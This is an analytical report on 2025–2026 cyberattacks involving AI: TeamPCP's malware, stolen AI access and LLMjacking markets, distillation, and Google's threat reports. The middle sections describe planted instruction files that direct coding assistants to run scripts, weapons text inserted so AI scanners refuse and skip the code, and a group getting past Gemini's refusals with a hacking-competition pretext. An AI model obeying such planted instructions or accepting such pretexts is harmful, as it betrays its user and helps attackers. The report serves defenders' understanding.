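DUSTMAKER also takes tokens from the working memory of the machines that run GitHub's build pipelines. The attackers can use these tokens to publish packages with a valid attestation, a signed record of how and where a package was built. Such attestations apply to software of any kind, although Infosecurity Magazine describes the technique as passing "AI coding automated trust checks". The attestations were also genuine, although some accounts claimed that TeamPCP forged them. ramimac.me explains that the attackers ran their code inside the real build system, which then accurately recorded that it had built the malicious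 package. A valid attestation is therefore poor evidence that a package is safe, even though it is good evidence of where the package came from.

### Files planted for coding assistants

A coding assistant reads certain files in a project's folder before it starts work. A programmer might use these files to explain how to run the project's tests or which files to leave alone. The agent instruction files in the six-hour campaign did the same job, but DUSTMAKER puts the attackers' files on the victim's machine for the victim's own assistant to read.

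DUSTMAKER adds or changes files in the hidden folders where AI assistants and code editors keep their instructions and settings. Techzine reports that these programs load the files automatically and that the files direct the assistant to run scripts without the programmer noticing.

This can work because the assistant is supposed to follow instructions in project files and cannot reliably detect when an intruder wrote one. It often has the programmer's access to files, passwords and the internet. It also runs many commands in an ordinary session, so a malicious one may go unnoticed.

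Some coding tools let a project's settings start a script before the model has read anything, so an attacker may not need to trick the model. Training the model to refuse harmful instructions gives no protection against such scripts. The public descriptions don't make clear how much DUSTMAKER relies on such settings and how much on instructions to the model.

The hidden folders are also a good place to keep malware because few programmers look through them. Files there may remain after someone removes the poisoned package, and colleagues who download the project may get them too.

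There is no public figure for how often an assistant obeyed DUSTMAKER's files. The nearest evidence is from a different campaign, in which Pillar Security says Claude Code detected and refused planted instructions within 82 seconds. That is one result from one assistant, and a less obvious instruction might have worked. Pillar Security also blames the attacker in that campaign for the Trivy breach, an attribution that McCarthy's tracker lists as a common error.

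Other attackers have adopted the method. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes a toolkit that plants files for 13 AI coding tools and has not been firmly linked to TeamPCP. This suggests that its makers expect some success, though perhaps not much, since adding a few files takes almost no effort.

Attackers can also publish harmful add-ons for AI assistants. In February, researchers at VirusTotal reported malicious packages disguised as skills for OpenClaw, the agent program found on the Recon and Bissa servers. A skill is a bundle of instructions and code that lets the agent do a new task. Google explained in May that a malicious skill can copy files or download more malware because OpenClaw has broad access to its user's computer. TeamPCP has similarly published altered copies of the connectors that link AI models to other software, according to SiliconANGLE.

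### Text aimed at AI security scanners

Some security scanners give a suspicious file to a language model and ask whether it is malicious. A model can explain what unfamiliar code does, while a conventional scanner may only compare the code with known malware. But the model also reads any ordinary text in the file.

Some of the group's loaders, the small programs that start the main malware, contain extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons that are unrelated to their code. According to SiliconANGLE, Google thinks this text was "likely intended" to make AI scanners refuse the file and skip the code below it. That seems likely, since it is hard to think of another use for the text.

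AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, so a model that mistakes text in the file for a request from its user may stop before analysing the code. If the scanner records a refusal as "nothing found", the malware passes. But if it sends every refusal to a person or a second scanner, the text draws attention to a file that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Defenders can also search for such text without AI, since few legitimate packages would contain it.

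Researchers could fairly easily test whether the trick works by running samples with and without the text through several scanners. The press accounts of Google's report mention no such test. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known worm payload got past npm's malware scanning in September, but scanners miss malware for many reasons, so this is little evidence that refusals were to blame.

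### What the code proves

TeamPCP's worm code became public in May, so outsiders can check some of these abilities. Datadog Security Labs describes how the worm searches a machine for command histories, network settings and saved passwords, reading up to five megabytes of each file. VentureBeat reports that the worm has a destructive component that activates when a victim revokes stolen tokens. Datadog doesn't call the code DUSTMAKER, but the two are probably closely related, because the code steals tokens from the memory of GitHub's machines, as Google says DUSTMAKER does.

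None of this shows how often the techniques aimed at AI worked, because the code would look the same if they had never worked. A planted file has an effect only if someone later opens the project with the right assistant, the assistant loads the file, and no permission setting or refusal stops the script.

Investigators would need the victims' machines and the assistants' logs to find the true number. Google said in May that Mandiant had handled numerous cases connected with the March attacks, but those involved SANDCLOCK, which had no techniques for AI. Better records may exist in Australia, where police said they had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished reviewing it, according to the transcript on ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026).

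### AI as the target

Several press accounts, including those in The Hacker News and SiliconANGLE, cover TeamPCP under headlines about AI agents stealing credentials.

DUSTMAKER is a conventional program, not an AI agent. It follows instructions its developers wrote in advance, and it can steal credentials from a machine with no AI on it. People wrote or directed the malware in TeamPCP's attacks, and AI tools were among their targets, whereas in the six-hour campaign agents fixed errors and managed the scans. DUSTMAKER also differs from programs like PROMPTSPY, which query a model for their next step while they run.

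The line is less clear when malware gets an assistant to do part of the theft. Google's November 2025 tracker described QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. An assistant that searches a disk on an attacker's orders makes some choices of its own, but it does only one task in an attack that someone else planned. DUSTMAKER's planted scripts, as Techzine describes them, leave even less to the assistant.

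TeamPCP's members may well use AI to write their malware. John Hultquist of GTIG assumes that all threat actors use it for something, but he described TeamPCP as part of a newer category that attacks AI systems rather than simply using them. TeamPCP's results are therefore poor evidence for Google's claim about autonomy, though they do show how much criminals can achieve without it. The police estimate of 500,000 credentials is far above the "thousands" in the six-hour case. TeamPCP took months, but it reached so many victims mainly because popular packages have so many users.

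Google thinks AI has helped make these attacks easier, because AI assistants have sped up programming and so have likely reduced how closely people check other people's packages. This is plausible, but the effect would be hard to separate from that of the general growth in open-source software, and attackers were poisoning packages before coding assistants became common.

### From stolen credentials to money

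The attackers first tested stolen keys against the live services to see which worked, and started exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours, according to Wiz's research as summarised on McCarthy's tracker. They then copied code, files and databases.

Kudelski Security tracked one set of stolen Amazon keys and found that they were used from four internet addresses, apparently on different kinds of computer. The second test of the keys may have been by a buyer checking that they worked, but one criminal using several computers could leave the same trail. The intruders searched 24 storage areas but created no hidden accounts, though the keys would have allowed it.

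TeamPCP sells some of what it steals, including credentials for AI tools, to other criminals. It also works with extortion groups, which ramimac.me lists as LAPSUS$, ShinyHunters and Vect, a ransomware operation with which TeamPCP announced a partnership in March. Wes (2026), in *TeamPCP shows why package cleanup is not containment*, describes a division of labour in which one group harvests credentials from poisoned tools and another tries them against victims. He also refers to at least one verified use of Vect's ransomware, so the partnership has gone beyond the announcement.

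The group has also extorted victims itself. It published their names on a leak site and threatened to release their data, according to an FBI alert quoted in Security Affairs' *FBI: TeamPCP Compromised Dev Tools to Steal Cloud Credentials*. The group's income is unknown. Police estimate that victims spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs, but the group may have earned a small fraction of that.

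### Arrests and imitators

Australian police charged two men from Perth on 26 August. An FBI official called one of them TeamPCP's alleged leader, although Krebs describes someone else as the central figure in the community. Neither man's guilt has been established, and police said more arrests were possible.

TeamPCP reportedly released its worm code on 12 May, then offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack. It scored entries by how often people downloaded the compromised packages, and said it would buy any useful access contestants obtained. Google expects others to copy the group's methods.

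The worm payload that Woollacott describes appeared in four npm releases in September, after a gap of 111 days. In October the worm appeared in another package, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). TeamPCP's remaining members could have been responsible, but so could contestants or strangers who had downloaded the code. The worm's name is weak evidence of who was responsible, because TeamPCP borrowed "Shai-Hulud" from an earlier worm that McCarthy considers a separate operation.

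## Extortion cases and black markets: stolen models, accounts and computing power

TeamPCP can sell logins for AI tools because the tools are expensive. The top versions of ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month per user, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist. Companies that connect their own software to a model usually pay for all the text the model reads and writes, so heavy use can cost far more than a subscription. The graphics chips that run the models are also expensive to buy or rent.

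A company's own AI can be worth stealing too. A drug company may train a model on data that no competitor has, and an intruder can copy the finished model like any other file. Prompts are usually worth less, but a company that sells an AI product may have spent months refining prompts that a rival could read in an afternoon.

### Two extortion cases

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in which attackers had copied AI models, source code or prompts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical, and media and entertainment organizations in North America and Europe. Press accounts describe two of the cases.

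A healthcare organisation lost drug research and a proprietary AI model to attackers who threatened to publish both unless it paid. A company that generates media with AI lost source code, prompts, skills, model scripts and credentials, which the attackers used in an extortion attempt. Mitchell doesn't say what they demanded from the media company, but Infosecurity Magazine, describing the cases as a group, writes that the attackers threatened to release the data unless the companies paid a ransom. The sums, the attackers' names and whether either victim paid are not public.

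Threatening to publish this kind of material gives extortionists leverage, because a trade secret loses much of its value once competitors can read it. If a complete model leaked, anyone with suitable hardware could run it. But the "model scripts" from the media company may only have been code for training or operating a model, which is less useful without the model itself.

It is unclear whether either group of attackers specifically sought the AI. Extortion gangs have long copied whatever looked valuable, and an AI company's servers hold a lot of code and prompts. The drug research alone might have been enough to extort the healthcare organisation. Google says attackers are increasingly targeting proprietary AI, and the two cases are consistent with that. But such cases would also become more common if criminals behaved as before while more of their victims built AI.

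The thefts are no evidence for Google's claim about autonomy, since none of the coverage mentions AI agents carrying them out.

### The April 2026 theft of computing power

In another Mandiant case, from April 2026, the attacker wanted to use the victim's resources to run AI rather than take its data. Mitchell gives the fullest account of the attacker's steps.

The attacker started with an exposed GitHub personal access token, a kind of password that lets a program act as a particular developer on GitHub. Developers sometimes leave these tokens in public code by mistake.

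The hackers used the token to reach the victim's cloud environment. The press accounts don't explain how, but a developer's private code may contain a cloud key, and a build pipeline on GitHub often has permission to make changes in the cloud.

The attacker then switched on AI services. Large cloud providers offer models from several companies, which customers may have to enable before use. An organisation that has never used these services probably isn't watching for their misuse, but an alert for their sudden appearance would give it an unusually clear warning.

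The attacker then used what Mitchell calls "containerised model access tools". These were probably gateways, which are programs that accept outside requests and pass them to a model. The attacker could have used a gateway to let other people use the victim's AI services without giving them the stolen login.

The attacker also rented computers with powerful graphics chips at the victim's expense. These computers can run any model the attacker chooses, including an open-weight model like the one UNC6508 is suspected of running in its victims' clouds.

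Finally, the attacker asked the cloud provider for a higher quota of graphics chips. Providers limit how many of these chips a customer can rent, partly because they are scarce and partly to contain fraud. The request suggests the attacker had reached the limit or expected to. It was risky, because a provider may review such requests or contact the customer about them. It is not publicly known whether this provider agreed.

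Cloud logs normally record steps like these, so the sequence is probably reliable. The purpose is much less clear, because Google describes it as sustaining unauthorised AI workloads, which could mean reselling access, training a model, generating images or running attack agents. The press accounts don't give the cost or how long the attacker stayed.

### How LLMjacking became a business

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 for the unauthorised use of AI models in other people's cloud accounts. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. At first the attackers used models that the victim had already enabled, but by July 2024 they were enabling models themselves. CyberInsider reports more than 85,000 requests to one cloud AI service on a single day that month. The April attacker used much of the same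 method nearly two years later.

The business has since become more organised. Techzine describes an operation that Pillar Security studied in December 2025 and January 2026, in which three linked actors found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Pillar Security counted 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers. The figure therefore shows how actively the criminals were searching, but not how many victims they found.

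Microsoft (2026) found similar motives in intrusions into three AI systems, one of them a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers tried to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the computing power.

Google published its own study of LLMjacking on 2 November, based on Mandiant's cases from 2026. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in while others make money from the access. Google calls the second group's services "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys behind a gateway and sell subscriptions to it. The gateway forwards each customer's request with one of the stolen keys, and the key's owner gets the bill.

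One such service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for what it advertised as unlimited access to advanced models, and ran up a bill of nearly $1 million for a victim. Jet Night would have needed almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so it probably earned far less from the victim's keys than the amount of the bill.

Some of the coverage makes the thefts look faster than they were. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) connects the $1 million bill with an attacker who sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, but *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes the two as separate incidents. If they were the same incident, each request would have cost about $2, which is possible for very long requests. But Google, as quoted by Muncaster, calls the charges that reached $1 million "cumulative", so they probably built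 up over a longer period.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, compared with Google's figure of more than $100,000 in a day. At a steady $100,000 a day, six minutes would cost about $420.

The best-known named victim is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Attackers stole one of its API keys and used $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, according to *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026). *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that METR wasn't paying for its use of the models. That may help explain why nobody noticed for weeks, since there was no growing bill to question. The case also shows that the value of the stolen service can be very different from the victim's loss. Google's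 figures are for fraudulent charges, some of which a cloud provider may cancel.

### What stolen accounts cost

According to Google's September report, average prices for logins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin more than doubled in 2026. Later that month the Financial Times reported discounts of up to 97% on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both can be true, since a $200 subscription that rose from $3 in January to $6 would have doubled in price but still be 97% off.

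Some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the AI company closes it, according to IT之家. Gizmodo describes Telegram sellers who offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. These promises suggest that accounts often stop working and that sellers compete on reliability as well as price.

Researchers generally collect prices by reading criminal forums and messaging channels, or by using software to copy the listings. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, found more than half a dozen services this way and believes they are a small fraction of the total. Rapid7 has averaged listings from five major forums to estimate the price of access to company networks. Press accounts of Google's report leave unclear which marketplaces Google followed, how many listings it counted and whether it used the mean or the median.

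These choices can greatly change the result. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* discusses Rapid7's figures, in which the average asking price for access to a company network rose from about $2,700 in 2024 to about $113,000 in 2025. A few very expensive listings caused most of the increase, and typical access still sold for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Another company, Cyberint, put the 2024 average at about $1,300, less than half of Rapid7's figure. A doubling in the average price of AI accounts could therefore come from a change in the sample.

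It could also come from a change in what sellers offer. In a hypothetical market, basic accounts cost $5 and premium accounts cost $40. If the premium share of listings rises from a fifth to three fifths, the average price rises from $12 to $26, although neither kind of account has become more expensive.

Asking prices also don't show whether anyone paid. Sophos, a security company, found two sellers, both new to the underground marketplaces, offering access to several AI models. Other users quickly endorsed them, but a seller can write endorsements from a second account. Rapid7 found that many criminal AI services were short-lived or deceptive, and some were just public models resold at inflated prices. It still concluded that the demand was real, which seems right given the number of sellers and the size of the bills Mandiant has seen.

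Prices are weak evidence of who the buyers are. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes it as highly probable that people in China use fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions on American models. Many of them may just want a good chatbot. If more people like that bought accounts, prices would rise without any increase in hacking.

Some cheap accounts come from abusing introductory offers rather than from theft. A service called Poison Claude says in its advertisements that it uses free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new accounts on its AI service.

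Stolen logins are nevertheless easy to find. Many come from infostealers, which copy the session tokens that browsers keep so that people don't have to log in every time. A thief with a working token needs neither the password nor the code sent to the owner's phone. Okta examined a collection of data from 5,871 infected machines that was released on Telegram on 2 August. It contained 561 Anthropic tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also contained 9,213 unexpired Google tokens, but Google uses the same login for all its services, so most of their owners may never have used Gemini. Mitchell reports that some infostealers now also look for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text.

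The price data support the conclusion that there is an active market for AI access and that sellers were asking more on average in September than in January. They are weak evidence that attackers' own use of AI grew, let alone doubled.

### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model, called the student, on the answers. The student can learn to imitate the strong model for much less money than it would take to develop the same ability independently.

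In February, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed. Reasoning is especially useful for training another model because it includes the steps as well as the result. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) adds that the prompts were in various non-English languages and that Google described those responsible as "commercially motivated".

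By September, Google was reporting that coordinated campaigns regularly targeted its models, some using more than 100 million prompts. The campaigns covered text, images, audio and video.

The largest figures are therefore about a thousand times higher than February's, but distillation may not have grown that much in seven months. The February figure was for one cluster of activity. A "coordinated campaign" could combine thousands of accounts over many months, and Google may have become better at recognising that they belonged together. The number of prompts also doesn't measure how much any student model learned. The coverage doesn't make clear how Google distinguishes a distillation campaign from a business customer who sends many prompts.

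AI companies commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and they sometimes let customers do the same. Google says that distilling its models without permission breaks its terms of service and is intellectual property theft, a position Ars Technica calls "somewhat loaded". Someone who distils Gemini doesn't take a copy of the model, and AI companies have trained their own models on a great deal of other people's work without asking. Google also has a commercial interest, because a cheap imitation of Gemini would compete with it. Ars Technica notes that Google presents itself as both victim and hero.

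According to Mitchell, the people behind the September campaigns hid their activity with proxy systems, fraudulent accounts and compromised credentials. Using someone else's credentials is wrong whatever one thinks of distillation. It may also save a lot of money, since 100 million answers at one cent each would cost $1 million. Distillers may therefore be buying stolen accounts, although Google's figures don't show how many of the prompts came through stolen accounts.

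### Whether stolen access supplies attackers' agents

Hultquist directly links the black market to the growth of AI agents. In a statement that Sugue quotes, he says that securing AI accounts will help protect everyone from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". He told the Financial Times that attackers gain an economic advantage because they pay far less for AI than defenders do.

The argument makes sense because an agent may send hundreds of requests to a model during one job, and each request usually includes much of the work so far. If a job took 500 requests at 20 cents each, running 100 agents on one job each would cost $10,000. An attacker with a stolen key would pay little or nothing. A replacement guarantee would also reduce the disruption if an AI company banned an account during an attack.

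It is less clear that cost was holding many attackers back. A gang that expects a large ransom can afford $10,000, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. Stolen access probably matters most to attackers with little money and in broad attacks where each target is worth only a few dollars.

The clearest evidence of the link is Anthropic's case of criminals who used a company's stolen key to attack other organisations. The case doesn't show how much of the demand for stolen keys comes from such attackers.

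A case in Google's November study involves agents more explicitly. TechRadar reports that an attacker used hijacked cloud access to run agents and to offer several leading models under the name D1337-KAIROS. The attacker also installed a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continued access. It used an AI model to work through instructions and then carried out commands on the machine. An agent was therefore running on a victim's computers, but it is not clear whether the victim was also paying for the model behind it, or whether any of the agents attacked other organisations.

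The link is unconfirmed in the other cases. It is not known who paid for the chatbot in the six-hour campaign, whether Recon's operator used the AI keys on its dashboard, or what the April attacker's workloads were.

The evidence is better for a link in the opposite direction, where agents steal AI access. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) describes a series of attacks by agents on companies that host AI tools for programmers. At least nine such companies disclosed incidents in October, and the attacks led to large-scale LLMjacking. Later updates added three more companies, but none had published technical details, so it is uncertain whether they belong to the same series. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which Google owns, so their account is not fully independent of Google's.

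If the October attackers used the stolen access to run more agents, those agents could help carry out further thefts. The attackers could also have sold the access to people who wanted a cheap coding assistant.

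## Google's reports compared, January 2025 to November 2026

Google published six general reports on hackers' use of AI between January 2025 and November 2026, and the September 2026 report was the fifth. They are easier to compare with each other than with Anthropic's or Cisco's findings because they come from one organisation, but any blind spot or habit of Google's can affect all six. The passages where Google says what it has not yet seen are the most useful for judging a trend, because a later report can show that this has changed.

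### 2025: malware that asks a model for code

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described AI as a way for hackers to save time. According to Mandiant's later summary, groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran used models such as Gemini to fix code, research software flaws and write phishing messages in several languages. They mostly failed to get round the models' safeguards and gained no new offensive abilities.

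By November 2025 Google was describing a "new operational phase", mainly because it had found malware that contacts a language model while it runs. The strongest case was PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used against Ukraine in June 2025. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the victim uses it, it runs Windows commands written by an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face and sends the results to the attackers. Its developers had set its two tasks in advance, which were to collect information about the computer and to copy documents from certain folders.

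PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious but unfinished. Its developers wanted it to request new versions of its code from Gemini so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and they built one variant to do this every hour. But in some samples they had disabled the function that installs the new code, and Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into a device or network.

Neither program was an agent. PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever the model returns without checking it, and a competent programmer could probably have written the same commands in a few minutes. The main benefit may have been concealment, because antivirus software has less to recognise in a program that doesn't contain its commands.

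The November issue also weakened one of January's findings. Gemini refused to help a China-linked group find flaws in a system the group had broken into, but gave useful advice after the group said it was taking part in a hacking competition. The group then used the same excuse for phishing and other attacks.

### February 2026: early interest in agents

The new malware in the February issue was HONESTCUE, which relied on the model for more of its programming. It requests the source code for its second stage from Gemini, then compiles and runs that code in memory, leaving no file on the disk. The second stage downloads and runs another piece of malware. Google noted that the request looks harmless out of context, which gives a model little reason to refuse it. A single VirusTotal user had submitted the samples, possibly to test whether antivirus programs caught them. Google suspected that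 one person or a small group with modest skills was behind HONESTCUE and was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

In the strongest case in that issue, a group called UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, GTIG saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The case involved no agent and no new malware, but the request matched the attack much more closely than in the issue's Pakistan case.

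Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in agents, and that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". The second statement was arguably already out of date, because three months earlier Anthropic had described the GTG-1002 campaign, in which Claude Code did most of the tactical work. But the statement comes straight after a remark about AutoGPT, a tool advertised as providing autonomous agents, so Google may have meant only tools like that one.

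Even so, the same issue describes how APT31, a Chinese group, told Gemini that it was trying out Hexstrike, which lets a model operate ordinary security-testing tools. APT31 had Gemini analyse test results for specific US targets. So when Google says it has not seen something, it seems to mean that its own evidence was not yet convincing, and others may already have seen it.

### May 2026: a zero-day exploit and agents at work

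The May issue led with a zero-day exploit that GTIG believes an AI model helped to develop. Several well-known criminal actors were planning to use it against many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google reported the flaw to the tool's developer and says it "may have prevented" the attack.

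The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written an exception that trusted something the code should have checked. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because the program doesn't crash or mishandle its input. A language model, however, can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the check.

GTIG thinks AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but the stylistic clues it published are good evidence only that AI helped write the exploit. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. The flaw was a logic error, which makes it more plausible that AI found it, but people find logic errors too.

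PROMPTSPY, the Android program in the same issue, gave a model more control than PROMPTSTEAL did, because Gemini chooses each tap or swipe and can react to the result of the last one. ESET, the security company that discovered it, had seen it use this ability only to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Google concluded that it could do more and described malware executing commands "devoid of human supervision", although an operator supplies the goal and can restart the program remotely. Some of its other defences look conventional, such as an invisible layer that intercepts the owner's taps on the uninstall button.

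In May, GTIG also reported the agents it had not seen in February. A suspected China-linked actor used two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, on two targets in East Asia: a technology company in Japan and a well-known cybersecurity platform. The actor combined Hexstrike with a memory system that recorded the targets' exposed systems, so that the agent could decide which scanning tool to use next. Strix divided the search for weaknesses among several agents and checked whether the weaknesses were real. Google described "minimal human oversight", but only of reconnaissance and testing, and it did not report a break-in.

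APT45, a North Korean group, received less attention but may have been just as important. It sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Six months later, GTIG found an automated system doing nearly the same thing.

### September and October 2026: from one investigation to a guide

The September 2026 report added the six-hour campaign and the Recon server. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google presented them as an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

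On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published guidance on ARTEX and similar frameworks. These are agentic penetration-testing tools, like Strix and PentestGPT, that attackers have repurposed for what the guidance calls "highly-automated intrusions".

The guidance matters for the trend because the best-documented breach in the September issue was a single investigation, and seven weeks later Google and Mandiant considered the problem common enough, or at least urgent enough, to write a long guide for defenders. "Highly-automated" is a weaker description than the one Google used 17 days later, and it could easily include attacks in which a person chooses targets and approves steps.

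Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, lists the frameworks that Google named in November: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI and PentAGI. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that one attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion against the American aerospace sector, and that another ran a modified version of PentAGI between late August and early October to scan organisations in Asia. Riley says attackers use these open-source frameworks to automate separate steps of an intrusion, which is again not a whole attack.

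### November 2026: exploit_agent

The main case in the 16 November tracker is a system GTIG calls exploit_agent. Like Recon, it turned up on a server its operator had left exposed.

The system takes advantage of the fact that a software fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. Suppose an update to a website plugin starts requiring visitors to log in before they upload a file. Anyone who compares the new code with the old can infer that the old version accepted files from anyone, and that websites that haven't installed the update still do. Skilled people have long made such comparisons by hand.

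According to Riley, exploit_agent continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, identifies the likely flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. It uses several AI models, some of them leading commercial models and others running on local machines. It targets n-days, flaws that are already public but not patched everywhere. GTIG thinks these may suit language models better than zero-days because the model has a limited amount of material to study.

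The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. It had scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker send commands to a hacked web server. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that AI ran the operation with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". Otto quotes a narrower claim from Google, that attackers had used AI tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That claim doesn't cover what happened after the break-in, so a person may have run the other scripts and chosen which data to take.

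It is also unclear how much of the stolen data came from exploit_agent's attacks. Some of it may have come from guessed passwords, which require no exploit. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, so exploit_agent may have succeeded often or mostly failed.

Attacks that use AI can fail. After developers patched two flaws in the PHP programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. But an automated system can keep trying after many failures, especially if someone else pays for the model.

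The evidence that the hackers spoke Russian consists of comments in the operation's files. One is an instruction to whoever sets up the system to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like something an AI coding assistant might write for its user. If so, the language is still evidence about the operator, because assistants usually answer in the user's language. It doesn't show whether a government was involved, and Google did not name a group or a state.

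The tracker's other evidence of speed involves PaperCut, whose software manages office printers. Attackers exploited two flaws in the software as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Riley reports that a campaign began four days after disclosure and eventually hit hundreds of organisations, and that the attackers are believed to have built their exploits with language models. In one case, they took control of the victim's Windows network within minutes of first gaining access. The researchers' result is good evidence that models can build exploits quickly. Attackers were already exploiting new flaws within days before they had language models, so the campaign is weaker evidence that models sped up attacks.

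### The meaning of "Stage 5"

The November tracker also placed the threat on a numbered scale. Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports that Google's analysts put it at Stage 5, meaning AI models have carried out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. The article does not define the other stages or say how many there are, so Stage 5 may not be the highest.

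Stage 5, as Mancini describes it, means that AI does several parts of an attack, though people may also take part. This seems to conflict with the slogan "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which Google used in a statement the same week. Both can be true if the human operator sets up the system, supplies the keys and collects the proceeds while the AI finds the flaw and breaks in.

By the press version of Google's definition, hackers had reached Stage 5 at least a year before Google announced it. Claude worked in several phases of the GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025 while people approved the main steps, and the six-hour campaign would probably qualify too. Google's full definition may be stricter.

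### September's limits after November

The main limit reported in September was that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Riley treats the November finding as the end of that limit, which is right if "pipeline" means the steps up to and including the break-in. Google says exploit_agent went from patch to attack without human involvement, which it had not said of any attacker's system before.

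The narrower limit that CyberInsider reported, which covers only zero-days, still holds. exploit_agent starts from a patch, so the software's maker must already know about the flaw. The zero-day from May isn't an exception, because criminals were planning the attack and may never have carried it out. None of the coverage reports that AI found the PaperCut flaws.

The broadest version, an attack that is autonomous from start to finish, is harder to settle. If such an attack includes choosing victims, taking data and making money from it, the published evidence about exploit_agent doesn't establish that one took place.

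The September report's finding that AI had brought no major leap in influence operations also seems to hold. In November, GTIG described a commercial contractor using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. Nothing in the coverage shows that the platform had reached that size or persuaded anyone.

A new limit is that agents running without restrictions leave a lot of traces. Otto and Riley both report that this makes them easier to detect for now. The limit applies to current tools rather than to AI in general, and an operator who wanted stealth could presumably tell an agent to slow down.

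| Issue | Main finding | Strongest case | Not yet seen or shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI saves hackers time | State-backed groups using Gemini for code and research | New offensive abilities |
| November 2025 | Malware calls models while running | PROMPTSTEAL, used against Ukraine | PROMPTFLUX able to compromise a victim |
| February 2026 | AI supports every stage, with early interest in agents | UNC6418's research and phishing | Agent tools in real use, breakthrough abilities |
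| May 2026 | AI use on an "industrial" scale | Zero-day exploit developed with AI | That exploit used on victims |
| September 2026 | Agents handle stretches of an attack | Six-hour credential theft | Fully autonomous attacks |
| November 2026 | Patches turned into attacks without a person | exploit_agent | Zero-days found and exploited without a person |

### Changes in attackers and changes in Google

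Part of attackers' apparent progress in the table, from using chatbots to carrying out unattended break-ins in under two years, is certainly real. But Google's sources, timing and vocabulary also changed over the same period.

Hexstrike is probably the best evidence in Google's reports that attackers' behavior changed, because Google reported on the same tool several times. In February, a Chinese group, APT31, said it was trying the tool out. In May, a suspected China-linked actor was using it against two companies. By September, Mandiant wrote that various threat actors were deploying it, and in November it was one of five frameworks that Google named. The change between February and May was smaller than it looks, since APT31 already had American targets in mind. But the spread from one group to several is hard to explain as a change in Google's wording. Anthropic, Cisco Talos and Unit 42,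 whose reports Google doesn't edit, also found attackers using agents in 2026.

Google has also been looking in more places. The January 2025 analysis focused on how hackers used Gemini, while the May 2026 issue also drew on Mandiant's investigations and GTIG's own research. Google could not have found exploit_agent through chatbot logs, because it runs on the attacker's server and uses several companies' models. Some abilities that appear new may have existed before Google was able to see them.

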